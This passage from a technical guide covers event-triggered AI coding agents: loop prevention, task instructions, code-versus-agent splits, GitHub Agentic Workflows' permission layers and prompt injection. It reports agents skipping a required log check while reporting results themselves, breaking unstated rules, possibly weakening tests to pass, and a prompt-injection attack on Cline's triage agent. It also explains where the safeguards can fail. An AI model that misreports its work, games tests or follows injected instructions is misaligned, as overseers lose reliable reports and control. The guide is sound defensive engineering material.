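Finally, an event may be out of date by the time an agent is free. Just before the run starts, the code should check that the alert is still firing, the issue is still open or the pull request still has the same latest commit. If not, the code can drop the event or replace it with the newest one. A brief fault that keeps coming back may still deserve attention, so it's better to log dropped events than to delete them.

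### An example with 60 alerts

Suppose 60 copies of an invoicing service lose their connection to the database at 2 a.m., and each one sets off an alert. The team groups alerts by name and by the group of servers they came from, and uses the same two details as the key. It keeps the default timers in Grafana, a common monitoring tool. According to Grafana's guide *Group alert notifications*, the tool waits 30 seconds after the first alert before it sends a notification, then checks every five minutes for changes to report.

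| Time | What happens | Runs started |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The first alert arrives and starts the 30-second wait. | 0 |
| 2:00:30 | Grafana sends one notification covering the 45 alerts so far. The receiver finds no record of the key, saves it and starts the agent. | 1 |
| 2:01:00 | The receiver's reply got lost, so the same notification arrives again. The receiver recognises the key and stops. | 0 |
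| 2:05:30 | The other 15 alerts have arrived, and Grafana sends a notification covering all 60. The receiver adds the new ones to the record of the run. | 0 |
| 2:20:30 | Grafana reports that the alerts have cleared. The receiver marks the fault as over. | 0 |

Grouping alone would have left four deliveries, each of which could have started an agent. The key reduces them to one run. At the prices in the earlier monthly balance, $1 for a run and $8.33 for the time to read its output, 60 separate runs would have cost $560 instead of $9.33.

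However, the agent starts 30 seconds later and with only 45 of the 60 alerts. It could wrongly conclude that a quarter of the service is healthy, so it should check which copies have lost their connection. The number of runs also depends on how the team groups its alerts. Grouping them by machine would have produced 60 groups and probably 60 runs.

### Agents that start themselves or each other

If an agent's own comment, label or commit matches its trigger, each run starts the next. Mercer, in *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, describes a user's August 2026 report of this. Claude Code was watching a pull request for review comments. After it dealt with one and posted a reply, it received that reply as new feedback. The user saw this happen four times in one session. "Mercer" is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents.

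The simplest defence is to ignore events from the agent's own account. GitHub does something similar by default. When a workflow uses its built-in access token, most events it causes don't start other workflows. A team may be tempted to use a personal token instead so that CI runs on the agent's pull requests without waiting for approval, but it then loses this protection.

Ignoring the account doesn't work when the agent posts from a person's account, as Claude Code did, because the filter would also drop that person's own comments. Mercer suggests telling Claude Code to skip any comment that ends with the exact label it adds to its automated replies. That stops the loop, but the agent has already started by the time it reads the comment. It's better to give the agent a separate account and filter out that account's events before a run begins.

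Two agents can also start each other, even if each ignores events from its own account. For example, one opens a pull request, the other reviews it, and the first responds to the review. If each run can start several others, the number of runs grows faster. With three new runs each time, there are 40 runs in total after three rounds. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows let a run assign only one further agent, which prevents this faster growth but doesn't end the chain.

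A counter can end a loop in which agent runs keep triggering more runs. Each event includes the number of runs that led to it, and the receiver doesn't start another once that number reaches a limit. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes this method in Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs in response to events. Lambda stops a chain after about 16 calls. Agent runs are usually much more expensive, so a limit of two or three makes more sense. Lambda misses loops that pass through services that don't carry the counter, and the same can happen with agents. If one agent opens an issue and another responds to it, the code that creates the issue has to write the count into it.

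A cooling-off period, during which the receiver ignores further events with the same key, gives people time to notice a loop, but on its own it may only slow the loop down. The script in Bob's post-mortem waited 20 minutes for a review and then asked again. On one pull request, it asked seven times without getting one. The eventual fix was to make the script give up after three attempts. Slow loops can still be expensive. Lulla and colleagues cite a report of an agent for fixing CI failures that used about eight million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in 48 hours.

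Ramp's system contains a longer loop. A merged fix leads an agent to write new monitors, which can fire and lead to more fixes. The loop can't continue by itself because an engineer has to review each fix before it is merged. That protection weakens as the number of pull requests grows. Some developers quoted by Lulla and colleagues warn that agents can open more pull requests overnight than a team can review, so people end up approving them without really looking.

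## Writing the task and dividing it between code and agent

An event that passes the filters starts a run with nobody present to fill gaps in the standing instructions. Whoever writes them has to include anything an engineer could otherwise explain during the run.

### What happens when the instructions leave something out

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do in that position. They wrote 48 fully specified tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on an access log, then made versions of each in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), and nobody answered the agents' questions.

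| What was missing | Runs that completed the task | Runs that completed it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents without a goal mostly failed to finish, while those without the constraints finished as often as before but broke a rule every time. The experiment's design largely explains that second result, since Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules the agents couldn't see and gave them tools that encouraged violations. A real job will offer fewer such opportunities to break a rule. But a team will probably notice a missing pull request sooner than an improper one, so the constraints deserve more care than they usually get in a typed request.

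Vagueness about the target is especially dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, in 2,208 wordings. When the wording named one exact target, 67.9% of the runs that took action did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fitted, the share fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action lowered the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are well behind the current best, so today's agents may guess less often.

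An event usually identifies its target, so the instructions should use that identifier instead of a phrase like "the new issue", which could fit more than one issue by the time the agent starts. GitHub's *Markdown*, a guide to writing tasks for Agentic Workflows, does this with a placeholder that the system replaces with the issue's number.

### What to settle in advance

For the failed nightly test, a team might write these standing instructions:

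> Find the cause of the nightly test failure in the attached log and propose a repair. Read the log, the failing test and every commit since the last nightly run that passed. Rerun the test three times. If it passes on any rerun, or an open pull request already repairs the failure, record that and stop. If it fails every time, find the commit responsible, undo it in the sandbox and run the test again to check. If the repair is under 20 lines, open one draft pull request that names the commit and includes the test results. Otherwise, post one comment with the same details on the "Nightly failures" issue. Do not edit, skip or delete the test. If you cannot tell whether the code or the test has the right price, post both possibilities in one comment, tag the billing team and stop.

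The paragraphs cover, in order, the goal, the evidence to consult, the steps, the permitted outputs, when to do nothing and when to ask a person. An engineer would rarely tell a colleague not to edit the test, but an agent needs this instruction because weakening a test is often the easiest way to make it pass.

An agent needs an output it can use when it stops without acting. If its only permitted output is a report, it may well write one even when it has nothing to report. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a "noop" output in Agentic Workflows, which logs that the agent finished without acting, and separate outputs for reporting a missing tool or missing data.

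When an agent asks a person a question, it also has to end the run, or at least stop any work that depends on the answer. "Ask if unsure" is a weak instruction, because agents don't reliably notice the right kind of uncertainty. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they acted almost as often on shared production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). How often they asked also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding tool. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked about unclear constraints, presumably because nothing showed them that a rule was missing. It's safer to name the situations that require a question, as the billing example does.

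Criteria and examples help with the judgments left to the agent. GitHub suggests defining each label, for example "bug" as incorrect behaviour with steps to reproduce it. A team could add a borderline case, such as a user who reports a documented limit as a fault. If two engineers would label that issue differently, they should agree on a label before giving the agent the task.

### A short workflow, annotated

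*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a complete example workflow from KubeStellar, an open-source project for managing groups of servers. The workflow starts whenever someone assigns an issue, and its job is to label issues that people have assigned to Copilot.

| Element | What the file contains | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mark the issue as accepted for work | The introduction mentions one label, but the task list has two |
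| Evidence | The assignee and the current labels | Both are plain fields, with nothing to interpret |
| Steps | Add "triage/accepted", then "ai-processing" | Clear and complete |
| Permitted outputs | Labels only, no comments | The settings cap the number at three, but only the prose names the labels |
| Doing nothing | Stop if the assignee isn't Copilot, "ai-fix-requested" is absent or "triage/accepted" is already there | An issue that a person accepted earlier never gets the second label |
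| Asking a person | Nothing | Reasonable, since no case needs judgment |

The settings also turn off the "noop" message and the automatic issue that reports a failed run, so if a label is missing, a maintainer has to open the run log to learn whether the agent stopped correctly or failed.

The instructions are fairly good, but the job doesn't need an agent. Every condition is an exact comparison, including a case-sensitive match on Copilot's account name, so a few lines of ordinary code could make the same checks and add the same labels.

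### What teams put in their instructions

Khelifi and colleagues searched GitHub for Agentic Workflows in projects with at least 10 stars and collected 1,248 instruction files from 276 repositories. The median file has 556.5 words of instructions, and the longest has 10,551. Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 294 files by hand. They could not label six of these, so the percentages refer to the other 288.

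Nearly all of these files describe a task (97.6%), an output (95.8%), constraints (93.8%) and a process (93.4%). Most also give instructions for different conditions, including when to stop early (87.2%). Fewer limit time, retries, cost or similar resources (38.2%) or require evidence for the agent's claims (36.1%), and only 19.4% include an example of acceptable or unacceptable output. Safety instructions appear in 25.0% and defences against prompt injection in 9.4%.

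Workflows not counted in the last two figures may still be protected, because the researchers labelled only the prose, while the platform enforces many safeguards through settings. In one workflow from Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project, the prose includes an instruction to post at most one comment, and a setting enforces the same limit. If the project had used only the setting, the researchers would have had no such instruction to count. A limit that exists only in prose is more worrying, because the agent may not follow it.

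The study also didn't measure the results of any runs, so we can't learn from it which instructions work. Longer instructions aren't necessarily better. Khelifi and colleagues cite research on repository guidance files in which the extra text could raise the cost of running the model by more than 20%, with mixed effects on success.

Teams keep changing these files. Among 348 files with at least 120 days of observed activity, 78.2% still received edits in the fourth month. That overstates how often a typical file changes, because a file qualified only if its first and last edits were at least 120 days apart, which excludes files that nobody edited after writing them. The typical project changed 31.2 lines per 100 in the first month and 5.6 in the second. Of all the edits, 44.8% affected only the settings, 37.8% only the instructions and 17.3% both. A team should therefore expect upkeep to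 be heaviest just after launch and to continue at a lower level afterwards.

In 29.6% of the 365 projects that Khelifi and colleagues traced, at least one workflow used instructions from another repository. If those instructions change and a project regenerates its workflow without reading them, it could accidentally change its agent's task. Edits to a project's own prose instructions take effect on the next run without regeneration, so even a one-word change deserves the same review as a change to code.

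### How dotnet/runtime revises its instructions

Microsoft's .NET runtime project, dotnet/runtime, uses an agent to help with that upkeep. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates CI failures and files issues about them. A second reads those issues and attempts repairs, then opens draft pull requests or asks the relevant owners for help. Once a day, a third reviews their output and the maintainers' comments, and proposes better instructions in a draft pull request. All three run on separate schedules, not on events, and pass information through issues, pull requests and run records.

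In one case, maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test that applied to a single platform. The third agent proposed a rule to send such cases to the people who own that area. An automated upload of the proposal failed, but the system saved the text as an issue. A reviewed version became part of the instructions in July 2026, so later runs could use the maintainers' correction.

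An earlier pull request shows why the instructions needed so much work. In *Improve ci-failure-scan emission rules and add daily feedback loop with KPI tracker*, the maintainer kotlarmilos (2026) set out to reduce false reports from the first agent and found several problems. A rule to ignore builds older than 72 hours had excluded 12 test pipelines that normally ran once a week or less, so kotlarmilos raised the limit to 14 days. The agent had also filed an issue for a fault that was already being repaired, because its instructions told it to search by test name, file path or software component, and this fault had none of those.

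The third fault is harder to fix by rewording the instructions. Each issue includes a snippet of error text that another system uses to recognise the same failure later. The instructions required the agent to check that the snippet appeared in the log, but the agent consistently skipped the check. A stricter revision required it to write the number of matches into the issue and file the issue only if there was at least one. But the agent still ran the search and reported the number itself. A short script could count the matches and block the issue without relying on the agent's report.

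The .NET developers have taken that approach with another monitoring agent. In its instructions, copied in Tessl's registry as *CI Pipeline Monitor*, scripts fetch builds and extract test failures, and the agent only does the triage.

### Larson's Dependabot agent

Will Larson, who works at the credit card company Imprint, describes the same change in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*. Larson wanted the company's engineers to hear about serious security vulnerabilities without anyone watching a dashboard. Dependabot sent its alerts to an agent, which had to pick out the critical ones, find the right owner for each and post a message in Slack.

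After a move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the agent became good at finding owners. It checked the files that list who is responsible for each part of the code, looked at recent commits and generally did what a person would do. But it was supposed to include only critical alerts, and it kept including high-severity ones and occasionally a medium one, even after Larson revised the prompt repeatedly and added several sentences that began "CRITICAL: you must". Larson did not send the messages more widely, expecting colleagues to complain.

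The new version put code in charge:

1. Dependabot sends an alert.
2. A script reads the severity and discards alerts that are low priority or need no action.
3. The script groups the remaining alerts by repository.
4. An agent finds the owners for each group.
5. A second agent writes the Slack message.

Larson reports that this works "100% of the time". That is believable for the severity filter, which compares one field with a fixed value, but it can't be literally true of finding owners, which still depends on an agent's judgment. Larson gives no error counts for either version.

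Larson describes an earlier case of this problem in *Building an internal agent* (January 2026). An agent was supposed to mark Slack messages about pull requests once the pull requests were merged or closed. It sometimes marked open ones as merged, and then nobody reviewed them. These occasional errors meant that people couldn't trust any of the marks, which made the agent worse than useless. Code can do the same task by checking a single status field.

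### Why exact steps belong in code

A newer model might well obey the severity rule, but applying it would still be a poor use of a model, because small error rates add up over a run. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and the order of steps belong in code, because a model samples from a probability distribution each time it decides what to do next. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a ten-step job goes entirely right about 90% of the time, which means about 38 faulty runs over 400 alerts a month. If correct code handles nine of the steps and the agent handles one, about 4 runs go wrong.

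Code also uses fewer tokens. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which describes a way to turn the proven work of operations agents into fixed workflows, puts an agent-directed task at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. A coded workflow uses 1,000 to 5,000 if it calls a model only for interpretation or classification, and none if it makes no model calls. For 400 events, replacing agent-directed tasks with coded workflows that make only these limited calls would cut the total from 4–20 million tokens to 0.4–2 million.

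The nightly test job divides in much the same way. A script can rerun the test three times, look for an open pull request that mentions it and start the agent only if the failure repeats. The script can often find the responsible commit as well. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, has a "bisect" command that tests the midpoint of a range of commits and discards half the range each time, so searching 16 commits takes about four tests. The agent then has to explain why the commit broke the test and write a repair. Afterwards, code can enforce the limits on the repair by rejecting any proposal that touches the test or exceeds 20 lines.

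Products already support this split. GitHub's *DeterministicOps* describes workflows in which coded steps collect and prepare the data before the agent reads it. At the payments company Stripe, coding agents follow "blueprints" that combine fixed code with steps where the agent has more freedom. InfoQ (2026) reports that these agents produce more than a thousand pull requests a week and that people review all of them. This shows that the arrangement can run at scale, but not that it works better than giving an agent full control.

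### Where the rule stops working

A rule can be precise and still give the wrong result. The 72-hour limit at dotnet/runtime was clear, but a script applying it would have skipped the same 12 pipelines every time without flagging a problem. Larson's filter has a similar weakness because it relies on severity ratings, which measure how bad a vulnerability can be, not whether Imprint's software uses the faulty part. A medium alert in the login system may matter more than a critical one in an abandoned internal tool. Code can apply the ratings consistently, but deciding whether a rating fits the case takes judgment. The team could have an agent review the discarded alerts once a week, when an occasional mistake would interrupt nobody.

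A fixed workflow also has to give the model all the information it will need beforehand. Goedecke, a software engineer, argues for agents mainly because they can fetch another file when they find they need it. Goedecke thinks coding itself is too hard for fixed workflows. Finding the owner of a vulnerability is a smaller example. A script could read the ownership file, but the file may be missing or name someone who left last year, and each exception would need another rule.

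*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compared the two approaches on translating COBOL programs into Python. The worst results were better and the results varied less when code was in control, but each attempt was more likely to produce a program that ran when the model was in control. For an unattended job that sends messages or changes labels, the worst case matters more, which favours code. If an engineer will review the draft anyway, a better chance of a usable result may be worth some inconsistency.

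*Compiled AI* (2026) bases the choice between code and an agent on whether someone can write down the workflow in advance. If the overall sequence is clear but some steps require understanding text, it recommends code that calls a model for those steps. It recommends full agents only for jobs where the agent has to discover the sequence as it works.

A team often can't tell which kind of job it has until it tries. Larson starts with an agent in control, watches where it struggles and then gives the prompt and some recent logs to a coding agent, which usually writes a working replacement in code within minutes. The logs are a good guide to which steps should move to code. A script can take over three calls that the agent makes in the same order on every run, but finding an owner should stay with the agent if the answer comes from a file one time and a two-year-old commit message the next.

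## Limiting what the agent can read, change and reach

Moving fixed steps into code leaves the agent with the steps that need judgment, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do in those. An instruction such as "do not edit the test" makes that edit less likely but doesn't prevent it. The agent may fail to apply the instruction, as Larson's security-alert agent did, or it may follow a sentence in the failure log that contradicts it.

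Software outside the model should enforce any limit that matters, because it works the same way whatever the model writes. If the agent's access token can't change the repository, every attempt to change it fails, whether the agent misunderstood its task or an attacker misled it. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating repository upkeep, describes an agent whose settings list the actions it may take. If the agent tries to open a pull request and the list doesn't include pull requests, the surrounding software blocks the attempt before it reaches GitHub.

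Some products also use a second model to check the first one's actions. The second model is separate from the first, but it can also be wrong, so it should supplement fixed limits rather than replace them.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows confine an agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows are a useful example because GitHub documents both the protections and several of their weaknesses. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the security design, explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain by default, so any program there can read the job's credentials and contact any address. This suits a script whose author knows what it does, but GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the legitimate ones.

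The design has three layers, each meant to limit the damage when something above it goes wrong. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how each layer can fail.

| Layer | What it controls | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The stages of a run, what each stage may do and what it passes on | A badly defined stage, or one that permits too much |
| Configuration | Which components a run loads, how they connect and which credentials each receives | A mistake or an overly generous setting |
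| Substrate | The virtual machine and the isolated containers that keep programs apart | A flaw in the firewall, tool gateway, container software, operating system or hardware |

If the substrate fails, the other two layers may fail with it. Careful planning also can't make up for a write token that someone gave the agent by mistake. To guard against that mistake, the default "strict" mode rejects any workflow that gives the agent's own job permission to write to the repository.

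In the nightly test example, the agent would start with a token that can read the repository but not change it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, states the requirement formally:

**permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅**

The agent has no write permissions, so it can't push a commit or close an issue, but it can read a customer's name in an old bug report and repeat it in a comment. One exception to look out for is "id-token: write", which lets a workflow obtain a short-lived credential for a cloud provider such as AWS. According to GitHub, this permission gives no control over the repository, but what the workflow can do in the cloud account depends on that account's settings.

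The agent runs in a container that GitHub designed to hold no secrets. If it did, an agent with a command line could search configuration files, login keys and logs for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public issue. The agent can use the compilers and other programs on the machine but can't change them, and the container covers selected folders with empty ones. The design has had at least one gap. A GitHub release note describes removing tokens and API keys that had remained visible in the container's environment variables. The container also can't hide a password saved in the code.

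The agent still needs a credential to call its model. A proxy in a separate container holds the credential and forwards the agent's requests, so the agent can use the model without seeing the credential. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate code already running in the agent's container, so a malicious package there could presumably make model calls at the team's expense. A gateway similarly holds the credentials for the agent's other tools, such as issue search, and exposes only the operations listed in the settings.

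The firewall sends the agent's web traffic through another proxy, which allows only listed domains. This stops the agent from sending source code to an unlisted domain. It can't stop the agent from sending the code to a listed domain that accepts uploads, so each domain the team adds for its packages may also let the agent leak data.

### Staged writes and the mistakes they let through

When the agent calls the tool that creates a pull request, GitHub only records the request in a file. After the agent exits, a separate job with write permission processes the file. Under GitHub's specification, that processing has a fixed order:

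1. Check that the request has the right format.
2. Check that the number of requests is within the limit for that type.
3. Clean the text of unsafe content.
4. Remove links to unapproved domains, if the settings list approved ones.
5. Check any request that targets another repository against a list of permitted ones.
6. Resolve references to items that the same run is creating.
7. Make the change on GitHub.

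Going over the limit is costly for the agent. If it may open three issues and asks for four, the specification rejects all four.

Before any write, another model checks the requests, the proposed patch and the original instructions for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. If it finds a problem, the workflow ends without making changes. GitHub runs this check with different instructions but on the same AI engine as the agent, so both could miss the same problems. Teams can add ordinary security scanners to this stage.

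Staged writes stop an agent from taking unlisted actions, taking too many actions or writing to the wrong repository. They're less reliable at catching secrets. GitHub rates its masking as highly effective for secrets registered with its system, but its pattern search as only moderately effective because it misses new formats.

These limits don't stop a wrong change that the settings permit. Suppose the agent makes the invoicing test pass by changing the rounding rule, and customers pay a cent too much. Its one small draft pull request changes files only in the right folder and contains no secrets or suspicious links, so it passes every check. GitHub's specification describes this remaining risk as "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" and recommends monitoring and periodic review. Someone who knows how the company rounds its prices still has to read the change.

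Each boundary also keeps a log. The firewall records destinations, the model proxy records summaries of requests and responses, and the tool gateway records calls. Monitoring inside the container also records when a program reads environment variables. After an incident, an investigator can compare these logs to work out what the agent did, even if the agent's own account is wrong. The logs don't prevent anything by themselves, and they help only if someone reads them or sets alerts on them.

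Someone with "admin" or "maintain" access can also undo some of this protection afterwards. If the write job fails, or threat detection blocks it, they can replay the saved requests, and GitHub applies them as if the run had succeeded. This is useful after a network error or a false alarm, but they should read the requests first.

### Exact permissions for two agents

The settings below would suit an agent that labels new issues and the agent that repairs failing invoicing tests. The label names and folders are invented, but the permissions and settings come from GitHub's current documentation and its *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

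| | Labels new issues | Repairs failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may read | Issues | Code, CI runs, issues and pull requests |
| Write job's permissions | issues: write | contents: write; pull-requests: write; issues: write |
| Permitted outputs | One labelling call, with at most two labels | One draft pull request; one comment |
| Permitted targets | The issue that started the run | Files in "src/invoicing/"; the "Nightly failures" issue |
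| Permitted content | "bug", "feature" or "question" | At most three files |
| Network | Basic infrastructure | Basic infrastructure and the Python package registries |

An agent that uses Copilot at the organization's expense also needs the `copilot-requests: write` permission to call the model. The labelling agent needs to read code only if the labels depend on which component an issue concerns.

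A list of permitted labels would also improve the KubeStellar workflow, which names them only in its prose. Some teams use labels to start other workflows, so an agent that can only add labels might still be able to start a release if nothing restricts which labels it adds. GitHub supports a list of forbidden label patterns for this reason, and the forbidden list overrides the permitted one.

For the test-fixing agent, the folder restriction enforces the ban on editing tests, which the standing instructions alone couldn't do. If the tests are in "tests/", a patch that edits one fails, even if it also contains a correct repair. The agent can't override the draft setting either. GitHub limits patches by number of files and kilobytes, not by lines, so enforcing the 20-line limit in the instructions requires a short script. The team can run that script in the threat detection stage, where a failure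 blocks the write.

The write job may open only one draft pull request, but its "contents: write" permission covers changes to code in general. The limit holds only as long as trusted code controls that job. A custom script there that passes the agent's text to a command line would undo much of the separation. A team that doesn't want the agent to post comments can drop "issues: write", provided it also turns off the default fallback, which opens an issue whenever a pull request fails.

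### Claude Code scheduled tasks and Copilot automations

Anthropic's and GitHub's simpler products draw the boundaries in different places.

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Claude Code scheduled tasks | Copilot automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can make changes | Its own repository, unless the settings add others | The selected repositories and any included connector | One private or internal repository |
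| Main control on changes | A separate write job | A classifier model, plus limits on the linked accounts | The tools the creator selects |
| Identity | A built-in workflow account or a separate app | The creator | The creator |
| Where the settings are | A file in the repository | The creator's Claude account | Outside the repository, visible only to the creator |

A Claude Code scheduled task, which normally runs without approval prompts, can reach whatever its repositories, cloud environment and connectors allow. By default, the task includes all of its creator's connectors, which are links to services such as Slack and Google Drive, and the agent can use them to write as well as read. An engineer who once linked Google Drive to find a planning document could give the nightly test agent access to Drive without noticing. The environment's list of permitted domains doesn't restrict connectors,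 because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. The creator has to remove each unnecessary connector by hand.

A team that wants a firm limit on branches needs a branch protection rule on GitHub, since the standing instructions can override the "claude/" branch prefix. But for runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, GitHub applies the rule to the access the creator connected. If that access can bypass the rule, so can the agent, so the same task could be safer in a junior engineer's account than in an administrator's.

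Copilot automations have a clearer outer boundary because each one can act in only one repository. The creator chooses its tools, such as those for pushing code or changing labels. Copilot can suggest tools for the task, but a person should check whether each one is necessary. Automations are hard to oversee because, according to GitHub, anyone with write access to the repository can create one, and even the repository's administrators can't see its settings. Administrators can see the sessions it starts, so they may learn that an agent had too much access only after it has run. Agentic Workflows keep their settings in a file, so a colleague can question a permission before anyone grants it.

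### Why the agent needs its own account

When an agent acts under a person's account, the records don't show which of them took an action. If a scheduled task posts in Slack that the invoicing fault is fixed, colleagues see a message from the engineer who created the task. They may trust it because they trust the engineer, who may not have seen it. After a bad change, an investigator has to search the agent's transcripts to find out who made it.

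An agent that runs with its creator's access also gets access that its job doesn't need. A senior engineer may be able to change dozens of repositories, while the test agent needs only one. The job also depends on the creator keeping that access, so a nightly check could end because its creator changed teams. If the creator's GitHub connection expires, Anthropic skips the task's runs and turns the task off after 72 hours.

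A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, avoids these problems. Its name identifies the agent, its permissions can match the job, and the team can suspend it without locking anyone out. On GitHub, the usual form is a GitHub App. GitHub recommends these apps for Agentic Workflows because they can create a narrowly limited token when a job needs one and revoke it automatically. Copilot's command-line tool can also now run in GitHub Actions with the workflow's built-in token, which removes one reason for using personal credentials. The organization then pays for the model instead of an individual. GitHub notes that individual budgets no longer apply in this case, so the team should set a limit per session or a budget for the organization.

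When an agent uses a service account, its pull requests carry an app's name, and GitHub's ban on self-approval may no longer stop the agent's creator from approving them. The team therefore needs a rule that someone else reviews them. An account also can't be held responsible for the agent's work, so the workflow file should name a person or team who is responsible for it and can turn the agent off.

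### A ladder of authority

A team can give the agent very little authority at first and add more as evidence accumulates.

| Authority | Example for the nightly tests | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report | Post the likely cause in a comment | Trial runs on old failures; a check that the access limits work |
| Propose | Open a draft pull request | Engineers confirm most diagnoses, and the reports save them time |
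| Apply reversible changes | Label a test as unreliable or rerun it | A long record of correct proposals for that exact action; a tested way to undo it |
| Apply any change in its remit | Merge a repair | A long record of reversible changes, including rare cases; an independent check that catches known bad repairs; a worst mistake the team can afford |

The record has to be long, because an agent that makes *n* correct decisions in a row could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05 for the error rate *p*. After 50 correct labels, the rate could still be as high as 6%, or 24 wrong labels among 400 issues a month. After 300, it could be as high as 1%, or four wrong labels a month. The calculation assumes that future events resemble past ones, which may not be true when an attacker writes the event.

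Evidence that an agent does one action well doesn't carry over to another. An agent that labels unreliable tests correctly may still write poor repairs, so the team should grant permission for each action separately. The agent's past record is weaker evidence after a new model, a major change to the instructions or an additional tool, so the agent should return to the previous level of permissions until it has a new record. It should also do so after a serious mistake.

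GitHub Agentic Workflows make some of these steps easy. In staged mode, the agent runs normally, but GitHub shows a preview of each write instead of making it. Teams can set this for each type of output, so the agent can post real comments while its pull requests remain previews. As a step between proposing and applying changes, GitHub can hold a sensitive operation until a named reviewer approves it.

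GitHub Agentic Workflows recently gained an experimental output that merges pull requests after they meet set conditions. Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* had reported that, in the technical preview, GitHub never merged an agent's pull request automatically and always required human approval. GitHub warns that a successful request for a review doesn't prove that the repository requires human approval, so a team that wants a person to decide should enforce that in the repository's own rules.

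An action should count as reversible only if its effects can be undone too. Removing a label takes a second, but it doesn't recall the notifications that went out or stop a release that the label started. Undoing a merge restores the old code but doesn't recall the invoices that the new code sent overnight. Most teams should probably never let an agent merge invoicing changes alone, however good its record, because waiting until morning for a review does far less harm than sending out wrong invoices.

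### What tight limits cost

Limits can also remove access the agent needs. The invoicing test may need a compiler, packages from a private registry, a database and a password for a payment service. If the firewall blocks the registry, the test fails for a reason unrelated to the original fault. The agent may then repair the wrong problem or propose a change it hasn't tested.

GitHub describes the container without secrets as a trade-off between security and usefulness. Many coding agents expect full access to the machine and break in a simple container. Rebuilding all the necessary tools inside the container would also have required opening the firewall to more addresses, so GitHub chose to share the machine's existing programs with it.

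Teams can often supply what an agent needs without giving it the access normally required to get it. A trusted setup step can download packages before the agent starts. A temporary database with invented customers can replace the real one, and a simulated payment service needs no real password. These substitutes take work to build and maintain, and they can hide faults that appear only in the real service.

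Another option is to let CI run the complete tests after the agent has finished. By default, pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't start CI, so the reviewer sees only the results that the agent reported. To start the tests, a team can supply another token, which GitHub uses to add an empty commit. CI then runs the agent's code, possibly with access to the secrets that the container was meant to keep from the agent. Either a person should read the code first, or CI should test these branches without secrets.

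Some limits block the correct fix. GitHub's default rules reject patches that change a project's list of dependencies, because a malicious package there could compromise the whole project. But if a test failed because a new package version broke it, the right fix may be to return to the old version. The team could lift the restriction, but a better option is the setting that makes GitHub open an issue with the proposed change and instructions for applying it. The team then keeps the agent's diagnosis, and a person decides whether to change the package.

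In general, limits on writing interfere less with an agent's work than limits on reading and running code. The team may have to wait until morning if an agent can run every test but only open a draft pull request, whereas an agent that can't run the tests may produce drafts that take longer to check than to write. It therefore makes sense to limit writes more strictly, and to widen read access when the logs show that a blocked request prevented useful work. But read access and network access need to be decided together. An agent that can read the company's private code should be able to reach very few outside addresses, even if each permission looks harmless alone.

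## Protecting the agent from instructions hidden in events

On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account can open an issue. If new issues start a triage agent, a stranger can both start a run and write much of what the agent reads, including text that the model may mistake for instructions.

This kind of prompt injection is more dangerous when an event starts the agent than when a person does, because nobody reads the issue first or sees the run begin. An attacker can also keep opening issues with different wording until one works.

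Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding assistant, used an agent to give a first response to each new issue. According to The Hacker News (2026), a configuration mistake gave that agent enough access to run commands that could compromise the project's releases. In February 2026, an unknown attacker used this weakness to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. That version installed another, non-malicious program on developers' machines and was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours.

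### How common the weakness is

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of the problem, covering 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. The researchers built a scanner that traces text from issues, pull requests and comments to any place where it could do harm, then checks whether anything stops an outsider from starting the workflow. The scanner flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all and judged 496 exploitable by someone with no special access to the project. Other people had already reported 153 of these, and the remaining 343 were previously unknown.

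An outsider's text can do harm in two ways. It can enter the prompt and steer what the agent does with its tools, such as the command line or access to GitHub. Wang and colleagues found this path in 103 of the 496 workflows. The text can also influence the model's output, such as a list of labels, which an ordinary script later in the workflow acts on with permissions the model never had. This path appeared in 419 workflows, and 26 had both. Removing all of the agent's tools closes only the first path.

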